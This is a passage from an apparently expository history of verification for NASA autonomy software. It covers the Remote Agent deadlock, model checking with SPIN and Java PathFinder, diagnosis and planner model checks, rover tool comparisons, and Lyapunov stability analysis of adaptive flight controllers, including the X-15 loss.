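The counter had recorded the new signal, but task A had already read the counter and did not check it again. If the signal had arrived slightly before step 1, A would have read 8 instead of 7 and stayed awake, and if it had arrived slightly after step 4, it would have woken A. The error occurred only when the signal arrived between those two points, which explains why it was so hard to produce in tests.

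The programmers had not put the comparison and the instruction to sleep in a single critical section, a stretch of code during which the system will not switch to another task. If they had, B's signal could have arrived before the comparison or after A was asleep, but not in between. A would then have either stayed awake or woken up, whatever the timing of the rest of the program.

The daemon had the same flaw in 1997. It could stay asleep after a condition was broken and leave the affected tasks running, whereas the two tasks in flight blocked each other.

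### The weekend experiment

The Ames group heard about the failure on Tuesday 18 May and offered to help. On Friday morning the Remote Agent team gave the group the executive's source code without saying where the error was, and challenged them to see how long formal methods would take to find it. The group decided to finish over the weekend, before the Remote Agent team returned from mission control on Monday. The group called this a "clean room" experiment because they had no contact with the people who had already diagnosed the fault.

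They split into two teams. The first read through the code on Friday afternoon and picked out about 700 lines that looked suspicious. On Saturday afternoon, the first team gave these lines to the second and explained how they were organised, but did not say where it suspected an error. The second team spent most of its time understanding the code. By Sunday morning it had written a small model of the suspect part in Java and run it through Java PathFinder, a tool the group had been developing since 1997 to translate Java programs into Promela for SPIN. SPIN reported the same deadlock that had occurred in flight.

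The group already knew, however, that the failure involved communication between a planner process and an executive process. Members of both teams also recognised the pattern from the daemon in 1997, and Havelund and colleagues acknowledge that this "contributed greatly" to narrowing the search. Once the second team was looking at the right few lines, it needed only about two hours to reduce them to a small model. People unfamiliar with the earlier error might have taken much longer or chosen the wrong 700 lines.

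In the experiment, human readers found a suspicious piece of code, and the model checker then confirmed that a particular order of events would make it fail. This is useful because a reader can suspect a race condition without being able to reproduce it. But the experiment does not establish that the group could have found the error by checking the whole executive before the flight, without the 1999 failure or any hints to guide them.

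Pecheur said in the slides *Model Checking for Autonomy Software* that verification had already found the bug "two years ago". The group had found the same pattern in the daemon and suggested the right cure, but the code that failed in flight did not exist yet.

### Why the earlier study did not prevent the failure

Havelund and colleagues give two reasons why the 1997 study did not catch the 1999 deadlock. The study was meant to evaluate model checking, and the group was neither assigned nor staffed to verify the whole executive. Programmers also wrote the faulty code after the study ended, so even a complete check in the spring of 1997 would have missed it.

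The second reason exposes a practical weakness in how the group had used model checking. Checking a model once covers only the version of the program it describes. To catch the new error, someone would have had to model the new code, and the first model had taken about 12 person-weeks. After the 1997 finding, programmers could also have done a much quicker check by looking for an unprotected gap wherever a task tested a counter before going to sleep. The published accounts do not mention such a search, and the same mistake appeared in the later code despite the warning about the daemon.

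Bernard and colleagues noted that the testers had chosen most of their tests to exercise the Remote Agent's models of the spacecraft, and had tested its general-purpose engines only as a by-product. They concluded, much as Pecheur had, that developers should verify the logic of such engines with formal methods, especially for concurrent software like the executive.

Other members of the team drew different lessons from the failure. Muscettola told McHale that the bug showed why NASA tested the software in space as well as on the ground. Nayak and colleagues wrote that it gave "strong impetus" to research on formal verification. The two conclusions are compatible, since a flight test runs the whole program in real conditions, while a model checker examines only the part that someone has modelled, but far more thoroughly.

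The deadlock is good evidence that a serious timing error can go undetected through thousands of tests and still stop software in operation. Together with the 1997 result, it shows that model checking can find such errors with very little computing. We can't estimate from a single case how often they occur or what share of them a model checker would find. The case also doesn't show that model checking would work as well for a planner. The requirement that two tasks never wait for each other forever is unusually easy to state, and SPIN looks for deadlocks by default, whereas engineers may struggle to write down what counts as a good plan.

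### The origin of Java PathFinder

The effort that went into the 1997 model prompted the group to automate the work in two parts. Java PathFinder automated the translation. Its developers chose Java because it had modern features and a standard way of handling concurrent tasks, and because the future of Lisp at NASA was doubtful. The translator was a 6,000-line Lisp program that took eight months to write. It accepted a large part of Java, and the group tried it on a 1,500-line game server and two NASA communication protocols. A later version checked compiled Java programs directly.

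The Remote Agent was written in Lisp, so the weekend team still had to translate the suspect code by hand. Java PathFinder was supposed to remove this step, but the experiment could not show how much labour the tool would save on a real Java program.

The second part was abstraction. The signal counters, for example, needed it because a counter that can rise forever gives a program infinitely many states. In the weekend model, the team made the counter return to zero after every third signal. This kept the model small, but nobody had proved that the shortcut preserved every error. It could also hide missed signals, since a task that missed exactly three would find the counter unchanged.

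The group later built a tool that replaced the counters with true-or-false facts, such as "the task's note equals the counter". The tool works out how each fact changes when a signal arrives. For example, if the note and the counter were equal before the counter rose, they must be unequal afterwards. When a fact could become either true or false, the model checker tries both. An automatic logic checker confirms each step, so the simplified program can do everything the original can, though it may also do things the original cannot. If the facts are badly chosen, the simplified program is too crude to show whether the original can deadlock.

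The tool produced a finite version of the Remote Agent example, but a person still had to decide which variables to remove and which facts to replace them with. Havelund and colleagues concluded that translation could be fully automatic and that the remaining challenge was to handle larger programs. Pecheur's button beside the debugger would have required the computer to choose the variables and facts too, or at least to make choosing them easy for a programmer with no training in verification.

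## Experiments on planner models, diagnosis models and rover software

The model-based parts of the Remote Agent seemed to require much less abstraction work. Engineers had already left most physical detail out of the models for the planner and the diagnosis engine, Livingstone, because neither could have searched a more detailed model. NASA researchers therefore tried verification methods on these models, then on the engines that used them, and also on the control program of an experimental Mars rover. They got results fastest when they checked a model alone, and had more trouble when they included the running software.

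### Checking a diagnosis model without its engine

A Livingstone model lists a device's components, such as valves and heaters, and the modes each can be in, including failure modes. It also describes how commands change the modes and how the modes affect the sensors. Separate software reduces each sensor measurement to a coarse value such as low, medium or high, so the model has a finite number of states. Livingstone's engine is much harder to check because it runs complicated algorithms on large data structures. The model only describes what the device can do, which is the kind of description a model checker needs.

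Pecheur's group worked with Reid Simmons of Carnegie Mellon University on a program that translated Livingstone models into the language of SMV, a model checker developed there. Pecheur gives an example of a property in Livingstone's notation:

(all (globally (implies (on (heater h1)) (high (temp t1)))))

In SMV's language this becomes:

AG ((h1.mode = on) -> (t1.temp = high))

AG means "at every moment of every possible run", so the property requires temperature t1 to be high whenever heater h1 is on. The translation was fairly simple because in both languages all components take each step together. Most of the difficulty came from the languages' different rules for naming variables.

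Developers could also request standard checks without writing a formula. Each mode had rules of the form "if this condition holds, move to that mode", and exactly one rule was supposed to apply at each step. If two applied, the model required a component to be in two modes at once, which is a contradiction. A single keyword made the translator generate the properties needed to detect these conflicts.

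Engineers at NASA's Kennedy Space Center used the translator on their model of a plant that would make rocket propellant from the Martian atmosphere. They wrote the properties in Livingstone's notation and didn't have to write SMV code. The model had 10^50 states, but SMV could process it in less than a minute.

SMV can do this because it handles whole sets of states at once, describing each set with a logical condition. The condition "the valve is open" covers every state with an open valve, whatever the other components are doing. The plant model also suited this method unusually well, because every state lay within three steps of the start and SMV needed only a few rounds to reach them all. SMV could still fail on other systems with 10^50 states, because for some systems the logical conditions become too large to store.

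The group later extended the method to check whether the device's sensors provide enough information for a correct diagnosis. The checker runs two copies of the model and looks for a pair of runs with identical sensor readings but different faults. If it finds one, no diagnosis program could distinguish those faults using the readings alone. Duplicating the model squares the number of possible states. *Practical Formal Verification of Diagnosability of Large Models via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cavada and Pecheur, 2003) reports on a four-week visit devoted mainly to testing whether the method was practical.

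### Planner models without time

Before its work on Livingstone, the group had tried model checking on a small planner model of an autonomous robot. They translated the model by hand for three checkers, SMV, SPIN and Stanford University's Murphi. The analysis found several flaws that testing had missed. SMV took 0.05 seconds and the other two took about 30 seconds each. A planner model is a list of constraints, which SMV accepts directly. For SPIN and Murphi, the group had to simulate the constraints with a large loop, and the checkers had to list the many reachable states one by one.

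The translation left out all timing, because these checkers checked only the order of events. This is a serious omission for a planner, because a plan that turns the spacecraft before taking a picture has the right order but still fails if the turn takes longer than the time available. The defect that the Remote Agent's testers found by luck depended on three durations, so a checker without timing could not have found it.

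NASA researchers were also trying Uppaal, a model checker that handles time, but Pecheur wrote that such tools did not yet scale to models of realistic size. Several years later, in slides titled *Software Verification for Space Applications* (about 2006), Brat described a project at NASA's Ames Research Center to translate planning models for another checker, SAL. He gave the representation of time and timers as an example of what might stop the method from scaling.

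### Why a correct model and a sound engine can still fail

Pecheur had warned that a planner could miss a plan even with a correct model and a sound engine. The number of possible plans grows exponentially, so the engine uses rules of thumb to decide what to try first and stops when it runs out of time. Checking the model alone therefore doesn't rule out such failures. Smith and colleagues accepted that some inputs would always make the planner fail in this way, and they tried to show that these inputs were unlikely.

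The Remote Agent's testers therefore ran the real planner on selected inputs. They described an input with 20 parameters, such as the start time, the state of the camera and the length of a turn, and chose between two and ten values for each. These values have about 30 billion combinations, before the testers excluded impossible ones. Covering every pair of values takes far fewer tests. For *k* parameters with *v* values each, the number is proportional to

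(v/2) · log₂ k

Doubling the number of parameters from 20 to 40 raises its base-2 logarithm only from about 4.3 to 5.3. The team's other set, which changed one value at a time, needed 1 + Σ(vᵢ − 1) tests, where vᵢ is the number of values for parameter *i*. There were 119 single-value tests and 126 pair tests. One program checked whether the planner had produced a plan in time, and another checked the plan against requirements the team had written as logical formulas.

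The single-value tests exposed 104 defects, and the pair tests added 25. Most of these defects therefore needed only one unusual value. The pair tests were more useful for finding inputs that made the planner's search fail. Nearly half of the 25 were failures to produce a plan in time, compared with about a fifth of the 104. The planner had no faults in flight, although the flight involved only a few plans.

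### Running the real diagnosis engine

Pecheur's group later built the test driver he had proposed for Livingstone and named it Livingstone PathFinder. He called the approach analytic testing. In *Simulation-Based Verification of a Propulsion Feed Subsystem via Livingstone PathFinder*, Lindsey and Pecheur (2003) tried the tool on a model of the X-34 space vehicle's propulsion system, which had 535 components.

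The tool sends a command or a fault to a simulator, passes the resulting sensor readings to Livingstone and compares the diagnosis with what happened in the simulator. It saves the state at each point, so it can go back and try a different fault without starting again. The simulator was a second copy of Livingstone that used the same model. This took little effort, but testing this way meant assuming that the model described the vehicle perfectly. Lindsey and Pecheur considered inaccurate models a main source of problems in practice, and they hoped to connect more realistic simulators later.

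Running the real engine was slow. The tool covered about 50 states a minute and took more than three hours to get through 10,216.

It also produced far too many error reports at first. Livingstone usually offers several candidate explanations for a set of readings, and the tool reported an error whenever none of them matched the simulated faults exactly. Only 137 of the resulting 9,621 reports were not trivial. In a typical trivial case, a valve had jammed but nobody had tried to move it yet, so the sensor readings were still normal.

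Lindsey and Pecheur then used a looser test, which reported an error only if every explanation included a fault that had not occurred. That left a manageable list of five reports, none of them trivial. But the test could no longer catch an important kind of error, in which Livingstone missed a harmful fault completely.

The order of the search also affected how quickly the tool found an error. It took nearly three hours to reach the first of the five errors when it followed each sequence of events to its end before trying another, but about four minutes to find an error when it tried all the short sequences first.

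In one of the five cases, a valve had stuck open, but Livingstone mostly attributed the fault to the sensor that reported the valve's position. Specialists traced the misdiagnosis to the model's estimates of how likely each fault was, and adjusting them solved the problem. An earlier run had exposed a bug in Livingstone itself, which did not restore its internal state properly when Livingstone PathFinder returned to a saved point. Some of PathFinder's results were therefore wrong until the developers fixed the bug.

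Analytic testing therefore found errors, but at 50 states a minute it could cover only a small part of the situations Livingstone might encounter. Few others seem to have tried to verify diagnosis systems. A later paper on software for NASA's fuel-loading equipment, *A Tool Chain for the V&V of NASA Cryogenic Fuel Loading*, cites this work as one of only a few attempts.

### Four methods on rover software

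None of these experiments compared the tools with ordinary testing by people given the same time and program. Brat, Giannakopoulou and colleagues attempted this comparison in *Experimental Evaluation of Verification and Validation Tools on Martian Rover Software* (2004), using the executive of K9, an experimental rover at NASA Ames. The executive carried out plans made of tasks with conditions, such as "start this drive within ten seconds of the end of the last one".

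Each of the four two-person teams used one method: testing, runtime analysis, model checking or static analysis. Four participants were NASA computer scientists and four were doctoral students in formal methods. After three days of training, every team spent 16 hours on each of three successive versions of the program. Brat and colleagues had put back 12 errors that the developers had fixed. One served as a training example and another turned out to be unreachable, which left ten.

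The table shows how three of the teams did on these errors. A data race occurs when two parts of a program use the same variable at once and at least one of them changes it.

| Error | Testing | Runtime analysis | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple deadlock | Found | Found | Found |
| A subtler deadlock | Missed | Found | Found |
| The most complex deadlock | Missed | Missed | Found |
| The data race | Missed | Found in every version | Found in the last version |
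| Errors in carrying out plans | Missed both errors involving malformed plans | Best result | Better than testing |

The runtime analysis team's main tool could predict a deadlock from a run in which none occurred. If one task locks A and then B, while another locks B and then A, each may end up holding the lock that the other needs. The tool recorded the order in which tasks took their locks and looked for such cycles. It gave no false alarms during the experiment. It missed the most complex deadlock because the tasks were waiting for signals, not locks. The Remote Agent's deadlock in 1999 was of the same kind, so the tool would probably have missed it too.

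The model checking team used Java PathFinder. Brat and colleagues gave them a ready-made abstraction in which any check of the time could return any result. This covers every possible timing, but also many impossible ones. The team spent hours establishing that one early error report described something that could not happen. They then wrote a more realistic model of time, which gave fewer false alarms but might have hidden real errors. The team produced fewer false reports with each version of the program, which suggests that the initial effort is worthwhile on a long project.

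The static analysis team could not take part in the comparison because their tool, PolySpace, worked only on C and Ada and looked for different errors. A run generally took eight hours, and one took 23. The team overlooked some obvious errors among the many warnings and reported some errors that were not real. They also found four errors that PolySpace was not designed to detect, because sorting through the warnings made them read the code closely.

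The experiment was too small to rank the methods in general. Each method had only two users, chosen for their experience with it, so nobody can separate the quality of the tool from the skill of its users. The errors probably favoured testing, since developers had already found all of them by ordinary means. This makes testing's poor result on deadlocks and races more convincing.

But the comparison also left out 18 errors that nobody had known about beforehand. Brat and colleagues excluded them because they could not tell whether some were the same error showing up in different ways. The testing and runtime analysis teams found many of these, including two deadlocks that the testers exposed by changing the priorities and timing of tasks. The model checking team found only two of the 18, both of which another team also reported. Model checking might have come out behind if the comparison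 had included these errors.

### Generating tests and monitors for K9

Two of the experiment's weaknesses were easy to fix. The testers had not tried enough malformed plans, and the runtime analysis team rarely used its tool for checking timing requirements because writing a formula for each plan took longer than reading the output. *Combining Test Case Generation and Runtime Verification* (Artho, Barringer and colleagues, 2005) describes a system that generated test plans and wrote the formulas automatically.

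Java PathFinder generates test plans from a description of the plan language. For each plan, another program writes the properties that a correct run must satisfy. If a plan has two drives, and the second must start within ten seconds of the end of the first, one of the properties might be:

[] (end(drive1) -> <0,10> start(drive2))

The rover's executive then carries out the plan, and a monitor called EAGLE checks the resulting record of events against the properties. Only the description of the plans has to be in Java, so the group no longer needed to translate the executive's 35,000 lines of C++ and risk changing its behaviour.

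Java PathFinder used symbolic execution to avoid trying every possible number in a plan. This technique treats inputs as unknowns and records the conditions that lead to each part of a program. Artho and colleagues illustrate it with a program that swaps two numbers if the first is larger, then checks again whether the first is larger. If the numbers start as X and Y, the program reaches the swap only if X > Y. After the swap, the first number is larger only if Y > X. No numbers satisfy both conditions, so the tool abandons that path. When the conditions have a solution, the tool uses it as a test input.

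Menzies and Pecheur report that the system exposed a flaw in how the executive interpreted plans, along with a potential deadlock and a data race. The same flaw had occurred in field tests of the rover before the developers fixed it. This is good evidence that the monitors could detect errors that mattered in practice. But they could check only the plans that the system generated, and only against properties that someone had worked out how to derive from a plan.

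### What developers adopted

In 2005, Brat's colleagues at NASA planned to apply the full range of methods to a new autonomous system: static analysis and advanced testing for the planner's engine, symbolic model checking for its models, and model checking for the program that executed the plans. NASA cancelled the project at the end of that year. Brat gives no reason, so the cancellation is poor evidence that the methods had failed.

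The project that followed in 2006 gave people a larger role in operations. It kept PLEXIL, a language for writing plans that could run both on the ground and on the spacecraft. PLEXIL's designers kept the language simple so that each plan had only one meaning and could not deadlock. This prevented some of the errors that earlier researchers had needed a model checker to find. The designers also used Java PathFinder to generate test plans.

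NASA released Java PathFinder as open-source software in April 2005, and it later became the basis of a checker for agent programs, which make high-level decisions using explicit lists of beliefs, goals and plans. Around 2011, researchers at the University of Liverpool checked an agent program for an unmanned aircraft against simplified versions of Britain's Rules of the Air. One of these rules requires a pilot to turn right when another aircraft approaches head-on. The checker looked for a run in which the agent had recorded such an aircraft among its beliefs but never ordered the turn. This kind of check can show that the agent makes the right decision from the information it has, but not that the sensors would detect the other aircraft or that the turn would be quick enough.

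NASA also continued to combine generated tests with runtime checks. Dimjašević and Giannakopoulou (2015), in *Test-Case Generation for Runtime Analysis and Vice-Versa*, applied this combination to AutoResolver, a 65,000-line Java program for keeping aircraft a safe distance apart. One property they checked required the program to find a resolution for every conflict between aircraft. Like the K9 work, this was a project by verification researchers, so it doesn't show that ordinary developers had adopted the tools.

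Static analysis made more progress in everyday development. Before the two Mars Exploration Rovers landed in 2004, NASA argued that an error that shut down one of the $400 million rovers overnight would in effect cost $4.4 million, one day's share of the price of a 90-day mission. Ames was developing its own tool, C Global Surveyor, which produced fewer false alarms because it was tailored to how programmers wrote a particular class of software.

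Commercial tools were in use by the time of the Curiosity rover, which landed in 2012. GrammaTech's *Mars Curiosity Rover Searches for Signs of Life* reports that JPL ran the company's CodeSonar tool on the rover's software every night. TechWell's *How Exhaustive Testing Ensured a Successful Voyage for the Mars Rover* (2013) describes the mission's use of static analysis from another company, Coverity. GrammaTech was advertising its product, but a nightly run is the kind of routine use that Pecheur had predicted for model checkers. Static analysis suits nightly runs because it works on the program as written and looks for things that would be errors in any program, such as reading a variable before it has a value, so nobody has to build a separate model or write a specification.

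SPIN's progress at JPL was less straightforward. Its developers at Bell Labs had promoted it for spacecraft in *Using SPIN Model Checking for Flight Software Verification*, arguing that existing verification was "intensive and costly". JPL researchers later worked on spacecraft file systems, which became more urgent when the rover Spirit stopped communicating 18 Martian days into its mission in 2004. They found that test engineers and developers readily adopted methods that borrowed ideas from formal verification but looked more like testing. The main difficulty then shifted from generating tests to deciding whether the program had passed them.

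In *Verification & Validation for PHM*, a talk on software that predicts equipment failures, Brat (2010) still called testing the most common way to verify software. He wrote that engineers checked requirements mostly by peer review. His examples of model checking involved design diagrams. Companies such as Rockwell Collins had helped connect diagrams drawn in Simulink, a widely used design tool, to checkers such as NuSMV, a successor to SMV. Like the Livingstone translator, this approach started from a description that engineers needed anyway, so nobody had to rewrite a finished program as a model.

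Pecheur's prediction was therefore partly right. Some engineers used model checkers when a translator did most of the work for them, as at Kennedy, but no translator did this for most software, so engineers still had to choose an abstraction and write the properties. Static analysers required neither step and became more widely used, though their users still needed to know how many real errors the tools missed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran a security-focused evaluation of such tools from 2018 to 2023, and Delaitre, Black and colleagues (2023) reported how well the tools found bugs in a range of programs.

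## Stability proofs for flight controllers that learn

A learning flight controller can fail even if its program has no bugs, because a neural network's weights may drift to values that make the aircraft oscillate. Model checkers and static analysers help little, because the danger comes from continuous quantities such as pitch rates and gains. Control engineers write differential equations for the aircraft and the learning rule together, and try to prove that no solution grows without bound. Rysdyk and Calise (2005) point out in *Robust Nonlinear Adaptive Flight Control* that many results in adaptive control come from the stability theory of the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov.

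### A quantity that never increases

A Lyapunov function assigns a number V to each state x of a system. It is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and never increases as the system runs:

V(0) = 0, V(x) > 0 for every other x, and V′ ≤ 0

V′ is the rate at which V changes over time. V behaves like the energy of a marble released in a bowl. Friction only removes energy, so we can tell without calculating the marble's path that it can't climb higher than it started. A Lyapunov proof uses a suitable V to show in the same way that a controlled system stays within bounds.

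Jacklin describes the standard way to prove that a system x′ = Ax is stable, where A is a fixed matrix. Engineers try V = xᵀPx, choose any positive-definite matrix Q, and solve AᵀP + PA = −Q for P. The system is stable exactly when P is also positive-definite. In one dimension, the equation is 2AP = −Q. If A = −3 and Q = 6, then P = 1, and V = x² proves stability. If A = 1, then P is negative and the proof fails, because any nonzero x grows forever under x′ = x.

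### A controller with one unknown

The simplest learning controller has one state and one gain. Let x be an aircraft's deviation from where it should be, and u the controller's command:

x′ = ax + u, with u = −kx and k′ = gx²

Suppose that a = 1, so the deviation grows if nothing opposes it, but the designer doesn't know this. The controller raises its gain k whenever there is a deviation, and g sets how fast it learns. Now take

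V = x²/2 + (k − 2)²/(2g)

Its rate of change is

V′ = x(x − kx) + (k − 2)x² = −x²

V never increases, so neither x nor k can grow without limit. V decreases by x² per second and can't fall below zero, so its total decrease is finite. Since x can't change abruptly, x must go to zero.

The number 2 appears only in the proof, and the controller never uses it. The same argument works for any other value of a with a + 1 in place of 2, so one proof covers every a, including a value that changes once because of damage and then stays constant.

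The proof assumes that the equation has the right form, that the command acts instantly, and that a positive command pushes x upwards. If damage reversed the effect of the control surface, raising k would speed up the divergence.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof gives no useful limit on how long the recovery takes or how large the deviation grows before then. When a = 1, the quantity x² + (k − 1)²/g stays constant, so the whole path can be calculated. If x starts at 1 and k at 0, the deviation peaks at about 1.4 before it shrinks when g = 1, but reaches about 10 after three seconds when g = 0.01. The proof holds in both cases, but a real aircraft might have broken up in the second.

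The final value of k depends on the initial deviation. With g = 1 and k starting from zero, k ends at about 2.0 if the initial deviation is 0.1, about 2.4 if it is 1, and about 11 if it is 10. A large gust leaves the controller with a high gain permanently, because the learning rule never lowers k.

A persistent disturbance causes more serious trouble. If a constant push d acts on the aircraft, V′ becomes −x² + xd, which is positive whenever x lies between 0 and d, so the proof no longer works. The deviation settles near d/(k − 1). This is never quite zero, so k continues to rise, roughly as

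k ≈ 1 + (3gd²t)^(1/3)

Parameter drift is hard to notice because the deviation gets smaller as the gain rises, so the controller appears to be improving.

The rising gain would be harmless if the command really acted instantly. But sensors, computers and actuators all take time. With a delay of T seconds and no divergence of its own, the aircraft follows

x′ = −k · x(t − T)

This loop becomes unstable when kT exceeds π/2. At that limit, the delay is a quarter of an oscillation, and each correction arrives just late enough to sustain the motion it should remove. With T = 0.1 seconds, the limit is k = 15.7. For the original aircraft with a = 1, it is slightly lower, at about 15.1. If g and d are both 1, drift takes the gain past that limit in about 16 minutes. The controller would hold the aircraft more and more closely until then, after which it would make the aircraft oscillate.

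A loop's delay margin is the longest delay it can tolerate, which here is π/(2k), or 0.31 seconds at k = 5 and 0.03 seconds at k = 50. A faster learning rate tends to raise k, which reduces the margin. Nguyen (2018), in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*, presents the same trade-off between learning speed and delay tolerance for adaptive flight control generally.

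### The F-15 adaptation law

The online-learning network on NASA's F-15 had many weights instead of one gain, but its learning rule had a similar structure. The design came from work at Georgia Tech. *Nonlinear Adaptive Flight Control using Neural Networks* (Calise and Rysdyk) surveys that work and its stability analysis, and *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues) describes the F-15 version.

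The pilot's commands first pass through a reference model, which computes how an ideal aircraft would respond. A step called dynamic inversion then uses a model of the real aircraft to work out which control surface movements would produce that response. The model is never exact, so an ordinary controller corrects the remaining error, and the network adds a further correction U:

U = WᵀB

W′ = −G(ZB + L|Z|W)

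W is the list of weights, and B is a list of signals built from sensor readings, control commands and constants, along with products of these signals. For example, the program combines the groups (1, roll rate) and (1, elevator command) to form 1, roll rate, elevator command, and roll rate times elevator command. Z is the learning signal, a weighted sum of the tracking error, its integral and its rate of change. G is the learning rate.

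The term ZB drives the learning, much as gx² did in the scalar example. The term containing L, which Larson and colleagues call the error-modification term, limits drift. For a single weight whose signal B never exceeds 1 in size, with L = 0.1, the L term outweighs the learning term once the weight exceeds 10 in size, and the weight then shrinks for any nonzero error. The damping is proportional to |Z|, so it stops when the error reaches zero, and during smooth flight the network keeps what it has learned.

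According to Larson and colleagues, a Lyapunov proof guarantees that the tracking error and the weights stay bounded. This is weaker than the scalar result, where the error went to zero. A bound is useful only if it is small enough, because an aircraft can break up while its tracking error is still finite.

Rysdyk and Calise list vulnerability to modelling errors as a drawback of dynamic inversion, and the network was included to compensate for those errors. Proofs for such networks generally assume that, over a limited range of flight conditions, some set of weights would reproduce the inversion error to within some bound. If damage produced an effect that no combination of the signals in B could represent, the network could compensate for only part of it.

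Besides the L term, the F-15 software had adjustable upper and lower limits on the weights, and dead zones that could make the network ignore small feedback signals. The engineers also had to consider the pilot, who is part of the control loop but is left out of the equations above. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues warn that long delays can cause pilot-induced oscillations, in which the pilot's late corrections reinforce the motion. In their simulation, the equivalent delay in the pitch response was 0.005 seconds for a healthy aircraft and 0.026 seconds for a damaged one with a trained network. They didn't consider this delay large, but only flight tests could show how pilots would react to the real aircraft.

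### Dynamics missing from the model

The scalar example becomes unstable because the designer left a delay out of the equation. In the early 1980s, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that every published adaptive algorithm they had examined had a similar weakness. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) pointed out that the stability proofs assumed exact knowledge of the system's relative degree, which determines how it responds to very rapid inputs. No engineer knows this exactly, because real structures bend, real actuators lag, and models become unreliable at high frequencies.

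The controller treated the simulated system as having one state. The system had two more, both heavily damped, which an engineer might reasonably have left out. The initial gains would have kept the system stable if the controller had stopped learning.

| Command | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable within 20 seconds |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | No instability observed |
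| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable within about a minute |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | Slow drift, then unstable within about nine minutes |
| 0 | 3.0, constant | Slow drift, then unstable within about 19 minutes |

At 16.1 radians per second, the missing dynamics delayed the response by half a cycle, so the controller's corrections reinforced the oscillation. A designer could avoid this by keeping such frequencies out of the commands, but could not control the disturbances. Rohrs and colleagues found that any sinusoidal disturbance, however small and whatever its frequency, caused drift. The time to instability varied inversely with the square of the disturbance that remained in the output, as the scalar formula implies, since drift there depends on d²t.

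Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers should consider these algorithms, as published, only where a "safety net", such as a switch to a backup controller known to be stable, could guarantee stable control. In a commentary printed with the paper, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström described remedies that several practical systems already used. A controller could check whether its inputs varied enough to learn from and, if they didn't, add small test signals or stop learning. He summed this up as "don't fit a model to bad data". Rohrs and colleagues accepted that varied inputs helped, but warned that a controller might still tolerate only extremely small modelling errors.

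### The loss of the X-15

The 1967 X-15 accident is the standard example of the dangers of adaptive flight control. A caption to Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight* quotes a NASA report that attributes the accident to "a stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller", but investigators described a longer chain of causes.

Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, the motor of a wingtip experiment began to arc, disturbing the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Nobody had tested the motor at high altitude. The pilot, Michael Adams, reported malfunction lights and the loss of his pitch and roll dampers, but ground controllers kept telling him he looked good. Nearly four minutes after launch, he reported a spin. He came out of it about half a minute later in an inverted dive. Seven seconds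 after that, the MH-96 adaptive controller began to drive the control surfaces back and forth to their limits at their top speed of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds later.

According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the original accident board found that technical problems had added to Adams's workload and that vertigo had contributed. It recommended a heading indicator in the control room and medical screening for vertigo. Barshi and colleagues give less weight to disorientation and more to the untested motor, the design of the aircraft's systems and ground control's failure to warn Adams. They list the MH-96, the adaptive controller, among the contributing factors because engineers knew that it tended to oscillate near its maximum gain. The controller did not start the emergency, but it probably removed Adams's last chance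 of surviving it. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from its oscillations destroyed the aircraft, and that Adams could probably have prevented them by switching the controller off when he took manual control.

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how the MH-96 controller could raise its gain past the stable limit. The controller limited its gain by detecting a small oscillation, but large, slow signals could saturate the electronics and hide that oscillation. With the gain too high, the control surfaces couldn't move fast enough to follow the commands. Because the same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, saturation in one axis could remove all control in the other.

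The MH-96 accident shows the danger of an adaptive controller that doesn't account for the limits of its actuators, which the simplest Lyapunov proofs also leave out. Engineers designed the MH-96 before the modern theory existed, so it had no Lyapunov proof, and the accident isn't evidence that such a proof can fail in flight.

Dydek and colleagues later designed a "provably correct" replacement that accounts for those limits. It calculates how much of the tracking error comes from a saturated actuator and learns only from the rest. In their simulation of the accident, the new controller recovered where the MH-96 had not. They also asserted that all of the X-15's roughly 200 flights would have been safe with such a controller. The simulation can't support that claim, because the simulated loss of effectiveness is the kind of fault that the new controller's equations allow for. The real flight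 also involved erratic electrical signals, a confusing display and a pilot who lacked reliable information.

Older mathematics would also have helped. Jeb Orr, who took part in NASA's later review of the accident, used describing function analysis to understand the oscillation. This method replaces a nonlinear part, such as an actuator with a maximum speed, with its average gain and lag for an oscillation of a given size. Engineers can then calculate whether that oscillation would sustain itself. Orr told NASA (2015) that designers who relied only on simulation might not have found this case.

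### Jacklin's objections and the replies

In 2008 Jacklin thought it highly possible that Lyapunov proofs would never provide the assurance that certification required, though he did not doubt their mathematics. He objected that a proof depends on a known model of the aircraft for every flight condition of interest. If damage changes the aircraft, he wrote, the proof establishes nothing about its stability.

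This objection is too broad. The scalar proof works for any value of a, and adaptive designs are meant to cope with unknown numbers. The objection is much stronger when applied to the form of the model. An engineer still has to know which quantities matter, which way the controls act and how much delay there is, and severe damage could change any of these.

Damping terms and parameter bounds both address drift, but both have drawbacks. In the scalar example, a designer could change the learning rule to k′ = g(x² − 0.01k), so that the gain slowly decays and can no longer rise forever under a constant disturbance. But with no disturbance, the deviation now settles at 0.1 instead of zero, because the gain decays until the aircraft begins to diverge again. Nguyen describes the same trade-off, in which greater robustness makes an aircraft follow commands less closely.

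Alternatively, the designer could cap k at 10, a method known as projection. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, drift could then never push k into the unstable range. But if damage raised a to 12, a gain of 10 would be too low to stabilise the aircraft. The designer therefore has to know in advance how much adaptation the aircraft could need.

In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues used projection to address unmodelled dynamics. While a parameter is at its limit, it stays constant, so the system behaves like an ordinary linear one and engineers can analyse it with standard tools. Their proof fills an important gap in the theory, but it applies only to linear systems whose properties don't change over time and whose states can all be measured. An aircraft may not meet those conditions during a failure.

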